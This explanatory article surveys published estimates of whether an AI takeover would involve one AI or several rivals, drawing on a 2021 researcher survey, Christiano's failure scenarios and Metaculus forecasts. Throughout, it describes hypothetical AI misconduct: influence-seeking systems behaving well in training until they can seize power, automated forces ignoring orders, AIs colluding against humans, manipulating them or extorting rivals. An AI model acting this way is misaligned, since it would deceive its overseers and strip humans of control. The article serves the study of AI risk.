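# Published probabilities that an AI takeover would involve several rival AIs or a single one

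## What is being estimated

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting power over humanity's future. Older writing mostly pictured a single machine that became more powerful than every rival, human or artificial, and then acted unchecked. But several companies now build AI systems of roughly similar strength, and it is just as easy to imagine a takeover by several AIs with different goals. A small group of researchers and forecasters have published probabilities that bear on which of the two is more likely. They give different figures, partly because they disagree about the future and partly because they answered different questions.

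### Loss of control and takeover

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule advanced AI systems, but definitions vary. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared published definitions and found no agreed one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open that humans might regain control, while the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large panel of experts, describes a situation with no clear path back. Some definitions apply only to AI more intelligent than humans, and others to any machine that is capable enough. The paper sorts scenarios by severity and by persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), from minor events that humans can easily contain up to human extinction. Because definitions differ this much, two forecasters who expect the same future could give very different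 probabilities of "loss of control".

A takeover is also more than a loss of control, because it requires AI systems to end up holding power and to keep it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that human control is a matter of degree. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. In a passive loss of control, competition and misplaced trust lead people to hand over decisions until nobody can follow or reverse them. In an active one, AI systems work against human oversight.

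A takeover is unified if one AI carries it out, or if several AIs do so while acting as one, with no serious conflict among themselves. It is multipolar if two or more AIs with different goals hold power and none of them can overrule the others. On their own, the words "unipolar" and "multipolar" describe any world with one dominant power or with several, whether or not humans are in charge.

### Singletons, takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

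Many of the published estimates concern a "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

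Under this definition, a singleton need not be an AI. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human). Another is a civilisation whose members have all come to accept the same basic values, because those values and the people who hold them would together count as an agency in Bostrom's broad sense. A singleton could also contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, for example by preventing arms races. A person who expects a world republic could therefore think a singleton almost certain and an AI takeover almost impossible.

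Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A faster takeoff gives the leader's rivals less time to catch up. The researcher Kaj Sotala, writing as xuenay (2016), thought that a takeoff of a few months would make a single AI more likely. Sotala also wrote that the number of AIs could stay small for a while if competitors found a breakthrough hard to reproduce, if few could afford the necessary hardware, or if regulation was effective.

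A fast takeoff might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage is relative to circumstances. A technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve very little today. Domination can also be harder to achieve than destruction, since an AI that could ruin every rival but would not survive their retaliation has no decisive strategic advantage. Having such an advantage also differs from being a singleton, because an agent could have the advantage and never use it, and a singleton could form by treaty, without conquest.

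In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but far from obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have this advantage if takeoff is fast. It would arrive in a world already full of slightly weaker AIs, some belonging to competitors and others working on security and monitoring inside the same company. This offers humans limited comfort, because they would then depend on the weaker AIs, which might team up against them or each independently stop taking instructions. Carlsmith therefore thinks that avoiding a single all-powerful AI is much easier than avoiding vulnerability to AIs in general. If he is right, a low probability of one dominant AI does not imply a low probability of takeover.

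### Four choices behind any figure

Whether a takeover involves one AI or several can depend on whether one counts AI systems, distinct goals or live conflicts. Carlsmith tentatively suggests counting each copy of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) as a separate AI. On that count nearly any takeover would involve many AIs, since developers run many copies of their models. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* instead assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate so well that one can treat them as a single agent. Researchers dispute whether copies count as one actor, and Sotala doubted that there is a sharp line between many collaborating AIs and one AI with many parts. The number of distinct goals can also differ from the number of live conflicts, since two AIs with different goals may have struck a deal that both prefer to fighting.

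Estimates can differ in whether they assume that humans have lost control. "The probability of a multipolar takeover" covers all possible futures, including those in which humans stay in charge, while "the probability that a takeover would be multipolar" is a conditional probability that covers only futures in which a takeover happens. Someone who considers any takeover very unlikely must give a low figure for the first but can give a high figure for the second. Converting the first into the second requires dividing by the probability of a takeover, which many sources never state.

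The estimate may depend on which period the question covers, because the years just after takeoff may look quite different from the final state. Hoffman argues that a multipolar world can either persist or turn into a singleton, whereas a singleton would almost certainly last because it would have the motive and the means to suppress challengers. If so, the probability that a singleton exists cannot fall as the date in the question gets later. A forecaster could then expect a dozen competing AIs in the first decade and a single power eventually. The argument depends on singletons being stable, and Bostrom was more guarded about this, writing only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies develop in the right way.

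The single power could be a government under Bostrom's definition, and nothing in the definition excludes a company. The literature on AI and national security treats a dominant state as a real possibility. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Bostrom's singleton and describes how a state with superintelligence could forcibly stop all other AI programs and make its dominance permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also discusses a state with a strategic monopoly, and treats AI that escapes human control as a separate danger. A question about "one dominant power" therefore combines the risk of a state dominating through AI with the risk of an AI escaping human control.

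### Three test cases

Suppose a thousand copies of one model take over the world and divide the work among themselves. If the copies share their goals, the takeover is unified even though it involves a thousand AI systems. But identical weights do not guarantee shared goals. Carlsmith raises the possibility that each copy wants power for itself, and compares this to cloning "a psychopathic egoist". In that case the copies' goals would compete, and the takeover could well become multipolar once humans are no longer an obstacle.

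Two rival AIs with different goals might agree to build a common successor whose goals are a compromise between theirs, leaving one AI at the end. How to classify this case depends mostly on the period the forecast covers. A forecaster asked about the first year should call it multipolar, while one asked about the final state should probably call it unified.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a more complicated fictional case, in which two AIs with goals of their own, the American Agent-4 and the Chinese Deep-2, confront Elara-3, an AI that serves the United States and its allies. The three negotiate a division of outer space and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Within about a year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. This outcome is hard to classify. It could be called a singleton because Consensus-1 has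 such control over AI development, but the three original AIs still exist and still have different goals. "Takeover" is also a poor description, since humans keep the Earth and a quarter of outer space. The scenario shows that such an outcome is conceivable but doesn't show that it is likely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project commented that events felt a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic.

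If one state controls the only superintelligent AI and no other power can resist it, the outcome is unipolar, and a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It is not an AI takeover, because some humans can still correct and stop the AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of catastrophe both from a malevolent state that wins a decisive advantage and from a state that fails to align its AI (to give it the goals its makers intended). Only the second could lead to an AI takeover. Estimates for singletons therefore include outcomes with an obedient AI, but estimates that assume a takeover do not.

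### Why the number of AIs matters

What AIs can do to one another after humans lose control depends on how many of them have separate goals. Hoffman describes several possibilities. A strong AI might conquer a weak one if it stands to gain more than it would lose, or the weak one might surrender on agreed terms. For instance, if the loser held 30% of their combined resources, the winner could change its own goals so that it would spend up to 30% on what the loser wanted. Groups of AIs might punish aggressors. A threatened AI might also rig its hardware to become useless if captured, leaving an attacker little to gain except through extortion. Something like extortion happens in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an open war but get three quarters of space because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. A single AI has no peers to fight,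 threaten or bargain with, so these dangers disappear, though its own goals may be just as bad for humans. Sotala doubted that humans could play rival AIs off against each other, as some people have hoped, and thought it more likely that the AIs would manipulate the humans.

### What a credence is and what can support it

No AI takeover has ever happened, so its probability can't be calculated from past cases. The published figures are credences, which are people's degrees of belief in a claim, expressed as probabilities. Someone with a credence of 70% should think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. A credence is different from a grade for the quality of the evidence. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies, covering AI models released up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that this label describes the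 strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. A reader could accept it and still hold a credence of 5% or of 60%.

Bostrom's 2005 note gives both a credence and reasons for it. The "singleton hypothesis" is that "Earth-originating intelligent life will (eventually) form a singleton", and Bostrom called it "more likely true than not", which implies a credence above 50%. Part of the support is a historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. The rest is causal argument. Better surveillance could make central control easier, a technological breakthrough could let its owner hold everyone else back, and a terrible war could build support for world government, though Bostrom grants that cryptography might make a singleton less likely. The trend seems the weaker support, because the United Nations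 is far from being an agency that nobody can challenge, and even if the trend did produce such an agency, it might not be an AI.

Other credences rely on a reference class, a set of past cases used as a guide to a new one. Choosing the cases is difficult. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book led by Grace (2014), one participant offered the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as proof that a few hundred people with better technology can defeat millions. Others answered that the Spanish owed much of their success to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI would find human allies too. The participants also disagreed about the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. One thought it might have been enough for world domination, and another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently survived the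 loss of much of its territory and most of its factories. If people cannot agree on whether the past cases involved a decisive strategic advantage, the cases can hardly yield a precise probability for a future one.

Hoffman sketches a model in which an AI attacks whenever it expects the captured resources to be worth more than the effort of taking them. The model helps to show what the probability depends on, but to calculate one, somebody has to put numbers on the effort that attack and defence would take, and those numbers are guesses.

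The remaining kind of support is an aggregate of other people's judgements, such as the median answer to a survey or the combined forecast on a prediction website. Aggregates tend to cancel out individual quirks, but they do much less to correct errors that respondents share, and people who work on AI risk have often read the same few books. If some respondents take "one dominant power" to include governments while others think only of AI, the median also combines answers to two different questions.

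## The 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) comes closest to an expert answer. The survey went out in August 2020 to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, some independent and the rest at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56%) replied. The summary came out in June 2021, so the opinions in it were already almost a year old.

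Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then gave the probability that each of five scenarios, or a catch-all "other scenarios", was the one that had happened. Their answers are therefore conditional on a catastrophe, which can happen without a takeover. Clarke and colleagues also did not ask directly how many AIs would be involved, so any figure for one AI against several has to be inferred from the scenario descriptions, which leave much unspecified.

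### What the scenarios imply about the number of AIs

In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and very little of what humans value survives. This describes a unified takeover, but only a fast one, so a researcher who expected one AI to dominate after a slow takeoff would have had to put that under "other". Respondents may also have read the description loosely enough to include a few AIs, which could be rivals. The blogger Scott Alexander, who discussed the unpublished full paper in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, summarised the scenario as ending with "one (or a few)" superintelligent AIs.

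Two more scenarios come from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought a catastrophe would probably not involve one powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise, and he considered these two scenarios more realistic.

Part I is about goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning is good at finding whatever raises a number, so AI might become much better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and better at raising profits than at serving customers. People can correct the measures for a while, but the system later becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and attempts at reform meet opposition from what Christiano calls "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". Human influence shrinks, perhaps without everyone ever agreeing that something has gone wrong.

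Part I clearly involves many AIs, but it may not be a takeover. In the version that Clarke and colleagues gave respondents, humanity permanently loses only "some influence" over the future, which resembles a passive loss of control. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) does count Part I as a takeover, because its use of the term covers any future in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions. If a takeover requires AI systems to end up holding power, Part I is a borderline case.

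Part II is about AIs that seek influence. Developers try out huge numbers of systems and keep the ones that perform well in training. An AI that wants influence for its own ends will also perform well, since that gets it deployed and trusted, so training may fail to weed it out. Such AIs behave well for as long as humans could recover from their misbehaviour. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes some automated systems fail, the failures spread, and the influence-seekers have more to gain from holding power after the collapse than from continuing to cooperate. Humans then face several powerful systems that they probably can't get rid of. Christiano adds that the same thing could happen quietly, for example if military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

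The survey's wording for Part II mentions "multiple AIs", so it is the best candidate for a takeover by rival AIs. But neither Clarke and colleagues nor Christiano specify whether these AIs have different goals or how they treat one another afterwards, so the takeover could also be unified. Part II may not require multiple AIs either. Christiano writes that the concern is the same whether the reasoning happens inside a single computer or across a whole economy. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects the same basic problems to occur within one AI laboratory, and the result would look more like the stereotype of a single rogue machine. Alexander also allows for a version in which one very important AI turns on humans, such as one that controls nuclear weapons.

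As the survey describes them, the "War" and "Misuse" scenarios are not AI takeovers. In "War", humans deliberately fight one another, causing a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. In "Misuse", one or more actors intentionally use AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war. Either scenario could involve any number of AIs. Misuse could produce a human-led singleton if a dictatorship used AI to make its rule permanent.

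### What the researchers answered

The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Despite the similar medians, respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario and 64% did so for at least three. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

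Individual answers for "Superintelligence" were an average of 13 percentage points from the mean, and this average distance ranged from 9 to 18 points depending on the option. Clarke and colleagues calculated that it would be about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. On this measure, the researchers were between a third and two thirds of the way to complete polarisation. They were also unsure of their own numbers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair die).

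Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. This could reflect a move away from the single-AI picture, but Clarke and colleagues point out that respondents may not have found a fast takeoff any less plausible. They may have come to expect that something else would go wrong first.

The medians for the separate scenarios can't be added to get a total for takeover. The medians for "Superintelligence", Part I and Part II add up to between 30% and 37.5%, but the median of respondents' own totals for the three was 50%. For example, suppose three people each divide 100% among three scenarios, and each gives 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%, although each person's answers add up to 100%.

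Mean shares can be added together if every respondent answers every question. A comment under Clarke and Martin's post gives the means as 16% for "Superintelligence", 18% for Part I, 16% for Part II, 26% for war and misuse together, and 25% for "other". The 26% seems too low, because Clarke and colleagues reported a mean between 15% and 18% for every named scenario, which would put war and misuse together at about 30% or more. Perhaps the 26% is what remained after subtracting the other shares from 100%. Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the means may cover slightly different groups of people. Comparing takeovers by one AI with takeovers by many does not require the share for war and misuse.

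### The share that involves many AIs

Christiano's two scenarios have 34% between them and "Superintelligence" has 16%. Many AIs therefore account for 34 of the 50 percentage points on the named takeover scenarios, or 68%. This figure changes considerably with what one counts as a takeover:

| Scenarios counted as takeovers | Points for many AIs | Share for many AIs |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence", Part I and Part II | 34 of 50 | 68% |
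| "Superintelligence" and Part II only | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| All three, plus "other" if it always involves one AI | 34 of 75 | 45% |
| All three, plus "other" if it always involves many | 59 of 75 | 79% |

The rows that include "other" are extreme cases. According to the comment under Clarke and Martin's post, at least a few respondents described "other" scenarios that were variations on the three named ones, but nothing suggests that all of them did.

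The 68% is only an upper limit on the probability that a takeover would involve AIs with conflicting goals, because "many AIs" also includes groups of AIs that act as one. We can't tell from the survey how much lower that probability is.

The 68% is also a ratio of averages, which can differ from the average of each respondent's own ratio. For example, one respondent might give 60% to a takeover by a single AI and 0% to a takeover by many, while another, who worries mostly about war, gives 0% to a single AI and 10% to many. Their combined answers give many AIs 10 points out of 70, or 14%. But if both assumed a takeover, the first would give many AIs 0% and the second would give them 100%, for an average of 50%. The published summary leaves out the individual answers, so readers can't calculate how close the 68% is to this second kind of average.

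Multiplying these shares by the probability of a catastrophe gives the overall probability of each kind of takeover. Alexander reports that respondents' median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Someone who accepted both that median and the mean shares would put the probability of a catastrophic takeover at 3.4% for many AIs and 1.6% for a single AI.

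The shares also concern how a catastrophe comes about, and a world with many AIs at that point could still end up with one. The comment under Clarke and Martin's post discusses whether one project could pull ahead after a slow takeoff. If AI speeds up technical progress while the rest of the world stays much the same, a one-year lead might be worth a hundred years of progress at today's pace, enough to dominate everyone. If AI instead speeds up the whole economy and society equally, a one-year lead would be as hard to gain as a hundred-year lead is now, and a single winner would be as unlikely as it is today. The truth is probably somewhere between these two extremes. The comment concludes that a faster takeoff makes a multipolar outcome less likely, but by a highly uncertain amount.

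### Overlaps, definitions and age

Clarke and colleagues advised readers to treat the results with caution and said they would do many things differently a second time. In particular, they noted that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The descriptions prevent some double counting. For instance, Part I excludes cases in which "Superintelligence" or Part II also occurs. But Christiano expects the collapse in Part II to come at a vulnerable moment, such as a conflict between states. One respondent could have classified that outcome under "War" and another under Part II, and the share for many AIs would then depend on how respondents classified outcomes as well as on what they expected.

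The definition of a catastrophe due to AI was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if someone had built it. Clarke and colleagues meant to include such cases but admitted that they should have made this clear in the instructions. At least one respondent remembered being unsure, though the researchers' best guess was that the ambiguity made little difference. It probably matters even less for the comparison between one AI and many, since people who included such cases would mostly have put them under "War" or "other".

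Some respondents may have adjusted their answers to seem reasonable. A commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled taking an August 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers, probably this one. The commenter felt uneasy about giving 65% to things that respected colleagues might put at 10%, but gave honest numbers anyway.

The age of the data is a bigger problem, because the researchers answered more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Most of the scenarios other than "Superintelligence" had been prominent for only about four years, and Andrew Critch's account of multipolar failure did not appear until March 2021. Since the survey, several companies have released AI systems of roughly similar strength to the public, which is closer to the broad deployment that Christiano assumed than to a secret project that surprises everyone. The same people might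 well give many AIs a higher share today, but this is a guess.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked researchers whether a takeover would involve one AI or several. In May 2023, AI Impacts knew of only two surveys that had asked AI safety and governance experts about the risks of advanced AI (*AI Risk Surveys*). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) measured how convincing AI experts find various accounts of the danger, not how probable they think each one is. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from May and June 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median forecast among experts was a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The published highlights don't mention the number of AIs.

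### The EA Forum poll of June 2026

A more recent poll mentions multipolar worlds but doesn't measure the probability that an AI takeover would involve several AIs. On 16 June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward posted *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. They work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. Readers could agree or disagree with the statement "Multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved".

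Tidmarsh explained in the comments that full agreement should mean "definitely true", and that a vote of 30% disagreement should mean "probably not". A vote is therefore roughly a credence that a multipolar world would lose most of its value if one came about, so somebody could agree completely while thinking that such a world is almost impossible. The statement also covers worlds in which humans remain in charge of the competing AIs. One commenter, Paolo Bova, started from that case and argued that most models of AI races predict a large loss of value, at least in the worst cases. Bova then considered worlds run by AIs, where faster optimisation might make the competition worse or better coordination might relieve it.

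Brazilek and colleagues do not seem to have published a summary of the June votes, so we don't know the number of voters or the average answer. They ran a second round of polls on 30 July, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026), and summarized the results in *What is the alignment community thinking*, which reports 1,444 votes on 15 statements. None of those statements is about whether a takeover would involve one AI or several.

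The June comments show how people understood the statement, and several objected to it or answered a different question. PipFoweraker disagreed with the word "will" because a bad multipolar outcome is possible but not inevitable. Ozzie Gooen thought that halfway reasonable powers could let smart AIs negotiate for them, and that the big question was who would control these worlds. StanislavKrym cited the AI 2027 scenario and expected rival AIs to give way to a common successor, ending the multipolar world. That forecast is closer to the question of one AI or several than the statement is.

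Another respondent, Zoe L, expected fierce competition among several powers in the short term, then either victory for one of them or more cooperation in the long term. Zoe L averaged the two predictions and slightly disagreed with the statement. Averaging is a natural way to answer a question that gives no date, but it makes the vote hard to interpret. Someone who considers the statement 70% likely to hold for the first decade and 20% likely to hold in the end would average 45%, but someone with no idea might also answer 45%.

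## The Metaculus question on a singleton

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter probabilities for future events. It combines them into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. On 10 November 2023 it opened the question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton (as opposed to a multipolar world)?* (2023). Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The question is more directly about one dominant AI than anything in the 2021 survey, but it isn't conditional on a catastrophe or takeover.

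The community prediction was 50% in October 2024, with 54 forecasters, and was still 50% in February 2025. The latest archived figure, from November 2025, is 33%, with 59 forecasters.

A few people could have caused much of this drop. The 50% came with a range of 17% to 74%, which on Metaculus normally covers the middle half of the forecasts. If those forecasts were evenly spaced and all forecasts had equal weight, five new low forecasts would lower the median by only about 5 percentage points. The rest of the drop probably came from earlier forecasters changing their numbers or the extra weight on recent forecasts. The question had only three comments, so at most three of the 59 forecasters had explained their reasoning there.

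### What counts as a singleton

Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, quoted the resolution rule in an undated comment written when the community prediction was 45%. According to Pfau, the answer is Yes if, within five years of the first deployment of transformative AI, more than half of world economic output "can be attributed to the single most powerful AI system", and No otherwise. To count as transformative, AI must raise economic growth to between 20% and 30% a year.

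That threshold resembles a definition by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which Metaculus quotes in another question. World economic growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after the industrial revolution. A similar tenfold increase from today's 2% or 3% a year would bring growth to 20% or 30%.

Growth this fast makes the 50% threshold easier to reach. At 20% a year, the world economy would be about 2.5 times as large after five years, and at 30% it would be about 3.7 times as large. Even if the leading AI took over none of the existing production, it would reach half of world output by accounting for about 84% of the growth in the slower case or 68% in the faster one. Competition between several companies with AIs of similar strength would normally prevent this, but one company with a lasting lead might manage it.

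The word "attributed" leaves it unclear how much of a medicine's value belongs to the AI that designed it and how much to the factory that makes it. Pfau guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus are ambiguous enough to shift a person's probability by more than 10%.

Even with perfect measurement, a share of output is a poor guide to who holds power:

| Situation five years after transformative AI | Answer under the rule | One dominant power? | AI takeover? |
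|---|---|---|---|
| One state dominates the world with an obedient AI that produces 60% of output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thousands of rival firms rent the same obedient AI, which produces 60% of output | Probably Yes | No | No |
| Two hostile AIs hold power, and the one with 55% of output can't overrule the other | Yes | No | Yes, multipolar |
| One AI controls all the weapons and humans can't overrule it, but others produce most goods | No | Yes | Yes, unified |
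| Two AIs with the same goals hold power and produce 45% of output each | No | Yes | Yes, unified |
| One AI has killed all humans, and nothing is bought or sold | Unclear | Yes | Yes, unified |

In the last case, one could argue that the AI produces everything, or that there is no longer an economy to measure. The distinction would have no practical effect, because nobody would be left to resolve the question.

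The time limit is another reason why the 67% left over from a 33% chance of Yes is not quite the probability of a multipolar world. If one AI defeats its rivals in the eighth year after transformative AI arrives, the answer is still No. The answer may also be No if transformative AI arrives after 2045, because Metaculus plans to resolve the question on 1 January 2050, before the five-year window would end. In February 2026, forecasters expected transformative AI in May 2040, which would leave enough time, according to a copy of another Metaculus page kept by Longterm Wiki. Read literally, "No otherwise" also includes a world in which transformative AI never arrives, but Pfau's quotation omits some of the wording, which may deal with this case.

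### Will one company dominate?

Forecasts on other Metaculus questions seem to put the chance of a single winner much lower. In July 2024 the site started a series called *Five Years After AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual tasks. One question in the series was *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024). The community prediction was 7% in October 2024, 3% in July 2025 (with a range of 1% to 14% and 58 forecasters), and 6% in November 2025.

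The median hides some disagreement here too. In October 2024, when only 32 people had answered, Metaculus also gave the mean, which was 14.1%, twice the median. Some forecasters must have put the probability of a dominant company far above 7%.

These figures are compatible with the 33%, mainly because the two questions cover different years. In October 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in November 2030. Five years after that is 2035, well before the date forecasters gave for transformative AI. They also expected the world economy to be growing by only 7.41% a year five years after AGI, far below the 20% that transformative AI requires. Similarly, on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, 166 forecasters gave only a 59% chance that growth will reach 30% in at least one of the 15 years after such AI arrives. A forecaster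 could think it quite likely that one AI will dominate in the 2040s and very unlikely that one company will dominate in 2035.

The dominant AI also does not have to belong to a company. Forecasters gave an 87% chance that a for-profit corporation will develop the first AGI, but a government could take over that corporation, and no company would direct an AI that had escaped human control. Unless a question says otherwise, the series assumes that AGI has not caused human extinction, which excludes scenarios in which a single AI kills everyone.

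The combined effect can be large. As an invented example, suppose there is a 33% chance that one AI comes to dominate, a 25% chance that this would happen within five years of AGI, and a two-thirds chance that a company would then be in charge. Multiplying these gives 5.5%, which is within the range of the published figures. The example shows only that the forecasts can be consistent. Pfau has pointed out that Metaculus forecasts about AI and extinction do not all agree.

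The same series includes *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024). The Metaculus forecast was 10% in January 2025, with a range of 5% to 26%, and 6% in November 2025. This forecast is even weaker evidence about the number of dominant powers, because several AI companies could be military powers alongside the existing states, which would be a multipolar world, and a single government could use AI to dominate everyone without any company having an army.

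### From a multipolar world to a multipolar takeover

None of these forecasts assumes a takeover. To get from the probability of a multipolar world to the share of takeovers that would happen in one, we can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new information. It requires two more numbers, the chance of a takeover in a multipolar world and the chance of one in a unipolar world:

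share of takeovers in multipolar worlds = (M × a) ÷ (M × a + U × b)

Here M and U are the probabilities of a multipolar and a unipolar world, and a and b are the probabilities of a takeover in each. If the 33% is accurate, M is 67% and U is 33%.

Suppose that 670 of 1,000 possible futures are multipolar and 330 are unipolar. If AIs take over in 15% of the multipolar futures and 30% of the unipolar ones, about 100 takeovers happen in each group. So although a multipolar world is twice as likely as a unipolar one, only about half of all takeovers happen in multipolar worlds. The table repeats the calculation for other takeover chances and for the older community prediction of 50%. All the takeover chances are invented for illustration.

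| Takeover chance in a unipolar world | Takeover chance in a multipolar world | Multipolar share of takeovers, if M is 67% | Multipolar share of takeovers, if M is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 50% |
| 30% | 15% | about 50% | 33% |
| 15% | 30% | about 80% | 67% |

The share of takeovers that would be multipolar depends only on the ratio between the two takeover chances. Chances of 3% and 1.5% would give the same share as 30% and 15%, so people who disagree about how likely a takeover is can still agree on that share.

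It isn't clear whether a unipolar or a multipolar world is more dangerous. In a unipolar world, no other AI is strong enough to stop the dominant one if it turns against humans. A multipolar world has more AIs that might turn against humans, and competition gives people a reason to hand over decisions before they can check whether the AIs are trustworthy. If the estimate of relative danger is off by a factor of two, the answer moves from 67% to 50% or 80%. The fall in the community prediction between February and November 2025 would move it about as much.

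The calculation also assumes that the number of dominant powers is settled before a takeover, but the takeover itself may determine that number. If an AI escapes human control, defeats its rivals and then runs most of the economy, the world counts as unipolar because of the takeover. An estimate of the chance of takeover in a unipolar world should include such cases. People who picture a world with one leading AI and ask how likely that AI is to misbehave will probably leave them out, and their estimate will be too low.

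Worlds without transformative AI also affect the estimate. Suppose they make up 20 of the 67 percentage points for No, and that no takeover happens in them. This leaves 47 points for multipolar worlds with transformative AI and 33 for unipolar ones. If takeover is equally likely in both, the multipolar share of takeover probability is 47 out of 80, or 59%, rather than 67%.

Finally, a takeover in a multipolar world can still be unified if one of the leading AIs seizes power alone or all of them act as one. If a third of the takeovers in multipolar worlds were unified, the 67% in the first row would fall to 45%. Metaculus doesn't seem to have a question on this fraction, which could be much larger or smaller than a third.

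### A small crowd and a resolution date in 2050

According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus awards points based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best average score by entering what they really believe. But a forecaster who answered in 2023 must wait up to 26 years for the score, so there is little reason to spend much time on this question when others resolve much sooner.

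Forecasters also have little reason to update an old forecast. Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, and a forecast stands until its author changes it. The site also has "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one moment. For the singleton question that moment was 13 November 2023, three days after it opened, so later updates can't affect that score. Forecasting closes at the start of 2035, about five years before the expected arrival of transformative AI, so the final community prediction will probably miss much of the most useful evidence.

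The scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only about futures in which someone calculates the scores. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance of a singleton, including a 10% chance of one that leaves no humans alive. This person would score best by ignoring the futures without survivors and entering 30 out of 90, or 33%. Nobody knows whether any forecasters reason like this, but if they do, the prediction is too low because it leaves out the kind of singleton that matters most for loss of control.

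Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) also resolves in 2050, but the distant date did not stop 220 forecasters from answering. They gave 18.1% to "Paperclipalypse", the world in which AI causes human extinction or something similar. A version on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, resolves in 2150, and traders there gave the same outcome only 7%. If both groups understood the outcome in the same way, Manifold's figure should be at least as high as Metaculus', because anyone extinct by 2050 will still be extinct in 2150. Traders can't collect their winnings after extinction, which may explain part of the difference. According to the market's description, both dates are "too late for profit-seeking bets". The two sites are also far apart on the question of a single AI. Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently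 long period*, which has a different definition, has stood at 64%.

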